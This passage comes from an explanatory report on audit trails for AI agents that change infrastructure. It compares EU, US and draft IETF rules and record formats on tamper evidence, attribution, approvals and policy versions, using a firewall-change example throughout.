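Even in critical infrastructure, the agent qualifies only if it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The European Union added that systems used only for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A recital of the original Act also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity,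 but recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties.

An agent that opens a port for the reporting team is therefore outside the class, but one that controls the fire alarms of a large cloud data centre could be inside. Classification depends more on the use than on the technology, so if the company had the same agent evaluate the network team's performance, it would probably enter the class through the Annex III entry on employment.

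A company whose system is outside the high-risk class may still be subject to other logging rules. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, an EU cybersecurity law, covers cloud, data-centre and managed service providers, among others. They must protect their logs from unauthorised changes and, where appropriate, record administrative account activity and changes to critical configuration files. These duties are more relevant than Article 12 to a hosting provider with a firewall agent.

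### Rules that ask for integrity or attribution

NIST SP 800-53, an older catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies apply to their systems, has more detailed requirements for the record itself. Control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit logs from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. For systems where a failure would do the most harm, the standard set of controls also requires cryptographic protection of the log's integrity, which a hash chain with signed checkpoints can provide.

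AU-10 calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions, which the organisation chooses. Its explanatory text gives approvals as an example, so an agency could include approvals of firewall rules. "Irrefutable" is too strong, however, because a thief with Dana's device and PIN could produce the same signature.

Another control, CM-3, comes closest to covering why a change was allowed. It requires organisations to review proposed changes to a system's configuration, approve or reject them with security in mind, and document the decisions. An agency could satisfy all three controls with a protected log, signed approvals and a ticketing system, and still have nothing that ties Dana's approval to 10.20.0.0/16 or to version 12 of the policy.

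Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities. It long required write-once storage for their electronic records. An amendment adopted in 2022 allows an alternative, a complete time-stamped audit trail with:

- every modification and deletion of the record
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes it
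- the identity of the person responsible, where applicable
- whatever else is needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original

The last requirement goes further than a hash chain. If someone changes /16 to /24 in a stored record, a hash chain shows that the record has changed, but this requirement means the firm must be able to recover the original "/16". The resulting trail covers only edits to the record, so it would identify the employee who edited the entry about rule 218 without establishing whether Dana had approved the rule.

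21 CFR Part 11 applies to electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration rules, for instance in drug manufacturing. It requires secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trails of entries that create, modify or delete records, and a change must not obscure what was there before. A signed record has to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as "review" or "approval". Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. This resembles the rule that Dana's signature must cover the exact change, although Part 11 doesn't require a digest or any particular cryptography.

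| Rule | Detection of changes to the record | Attribution | Reason the action was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Not expressly | Only the people who verify biometric matches | No |
| NIST AU-9 | Yes | No | No |
| NIST AU-10 | Not directly | Yes, for chosen actions | No |
| Rule 17a-4, audit-trail alternative | Yes, and recovery of the original | Yes, for whoever changed the record | No |
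| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes | Yes | Only the meaning of a signature |

None of these rules calls for recording the policy version or the system's state before the change, so a company could comply with every rule in the table and still be unable to re-check the gateway's decision.

### What a hash contributes in a US court

A hash can help get a record admitted as evidence. Since December 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and (14) have let a party authenticate electronic evidence with a qualified person's written certification instead of live testimony. Paragraph 13 covers records generated by a process that produces accurate results, so one of the company's engineers could certify how the gateway writes its log. Paragraph 14 covers data copied from a device or file, and a forensic examiner would typically certify that the copy and the original have the same hash. The party must give the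 other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification. Even an unchallenged certification establishes only that the evidence is authentic, so the opponent can still argue that the log is irrelevant, inaccurate or incomplete, or that Dana's statements in it are hearsay. A matching hash also does not rule out edits made before the examiner copied the file, so the company would still need its witnesses' checkpoints from September.

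### Standards still in preparation

The AI Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Union has now told the Commission to request the necessary standards "without undue delay".

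The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight. Because it is a draft, following it creates no presumption of conformity. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, went to a ballot as a draft international standard in 2025. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, describes it as an information model for AI system logging and notes that neither it nor the AI Act prescribes an interoperable record format with integrity properties. A company that follows ISO/IEC 24970 would therefore still have to choose its own way of detecting edits.

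AIMS, the IETF working-group draft that does not treat confirmations as authorisation, requires tamper-evident audit records. It lists their minimum contents, including the agent, the person it acts for, the resource or tool, the requested action, the authorisation decision and the time. The list omits the arguments that determine the action's effect. For example, an entry could satisfy the list by recording that the operations agent asked to "add a rule" on fw-prod-01 for Dana and that the server allowed it at 14:05. The entry would not need to include the port or the address range, so it could equally describe rule 219.

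### What the proposed record formats contain

Several people have proposed more detailed formats as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless renewed or replaced. An individual draft has no standing as a standard, even if its cover page gives "Standards Track" as the intended status. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) has such a cover page, but when Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026, the IETF's tracker listed it as an individual draft with no intended status. Sahu alone cites seven competing drafts with signed or chained records of agent actions.

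The second version of the Agent Audit Trail, from August 2026, is the most extensive of the three formats compared here. Each record identifies the agent, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and contains the digest of the previous record. The record of a tool call must also include a digest of the call's parameters. A new field shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action, because a log written afterwards can't show that any check took place beforehand.

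For high-risk systems, Sharif requires a record before every action that changes an outside system. For other systems, this requirement covers only refusals and requests passed to a person. Dana's agent is not high-risk, so its gateway could open the port first and write the record later without violating the format.

Sharif's own example, a payment of £500, has a more serious gap. The record written before the payment contains the decision "approve", the amount and the policy label "payment-policy-v3.2", but no digest of the payment's parameters. That digest appears only in the record written afterwards, which refers back to the decision. The log therefore can't show that the payee was already fixed when the decision was made. The example also includes a record of a sanctions check call that is labelled as written before execution but gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which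 can't be known until the call has finished.

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes signed records with separate digests of a call's arguments and its result. For file edits, a record contains a digest of the new content and optionally one of the old, which together cover a single file's state before and after the edit. The proposal has no equivalent for a firewall or a database. If Dana's change goes through a tool, the record can show that the tool ran and what it returned, but not which 41 rules were there before.

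Msebenzi's format also has a field for the earlier authorisation. This field contains a digest of the request, which must match the digest in the record of the action to show that the approved request is the one recorded. This would tie an approval to the request's arguments if the field led to a real approval, but Msebenzi states that in the existing software the field contains only the record's own digest. A record can also show that a "user" made the decision, but it has no field for that user's name.

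A verifier judges each of these records valid, invalid or unverifiable. If someone changes only the digest of the arguments, a comparison within the record fails before the verifier checks the signature, and the verdict is "unverifiable" rather than "invalid". An unreachable key server produces the same verdict, so an auditor needs to know which check failed.

Sahu's receipts are much simpler. They contain an identifier, the kind of action, its parameters, whether it succeeded, the time, and optionally the agent and the user. Sahu promises a record of the policy decision in the summary, but the format has no dedicated field for one. A company could put the policy digest, the state digests and the approval among the parameters, where the signature covers them. If it added them as new fields instead, the signature would not cover them, and only the link in the next receipt would protect them.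 The newest receipt has no later receipt linking to it, so anyone could change those fields unnoticed.

| Format | Arguments | Pre-state | Post-state | Approval bound to the arguments | Policy digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, minimum fields | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sharif | Digest | No | No, only a digest of the tool's response | No | No, only a label |
| Msebenzi | Digest | File edits only, optional | File edits only | Planned, but not working yet | No |
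| Sahu | Whatever the company includes | No field | No field | No field | No field |

Sharif and Msebenzi also start a new chain for each session. If the agent added rule 219 in a session of its own, the company could delete that session without breaking any other chain. Others could detect the deletion only if the company had already recorded the start of every session in a common log or given it to a witness.

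SCITT, published as RFC 9943, can supply that common log. It is an architecture for transparency services, which register signed statements and issue receipts for them. A statement can contain almost anything, so SCITT doesn't fill any of the gaps in the table by itself. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) also leaves the record format open, according to Sahu.

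### Claims of compliance

Vendors may advertise a format as compliant with the AI Act, but such claims need checking against the law. Sharif, whose draft names the company CyberSecAI, includes a compliance checklist for Article 12 with several errors:

| Sharif's draft | The legal text |
|---|---|
| The duties apply from August 2026 | They apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 12(1) has four sub-points on what to record | The four points are in Article 12(3) and apply only to remote biometric identification |
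| Article 12(2) requires conformity with recognised standards | It describes which events the log must capture |
| Article 12(3) sets the six-month minimum | Articles 19 and 26 set it |
| Article 12(4) deals with credit institutions | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph |

The draft also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338. The format still has some use despite these mistakes, and its hash chain provides more protection than Article 12 requires. But a company shouldn't treat the checklist as legal advice.

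The company could still adopt the Agent Audit Trail and fill the gaps itself, because the format allows extra fields in the description of an action and the chain covers them. For Dana's rule, the gateway's decision record could contain this:

```
"action_detail": {
  "decision_type": "approve",
  "policy_ref": "firewall-changes-v12",
  "example_action_hash": "7c1e…a9",
  "example_policy_hash": "b94d…17",
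  "example_pre_state_hash": "2f60…c4",
  "example_approval_hash": "d8a3…5e"
}
```

The first two fields belong to Sharif's format, and the other four are invented additions. A standard verifier would detect later edits to any of the six, provided the next record was intact. It would not check the rules that the approval must cover the same action digest and that the policy digest must match the version in force at 14:05. The company would have to publish these rules with its records and give the auditor software that applies them.
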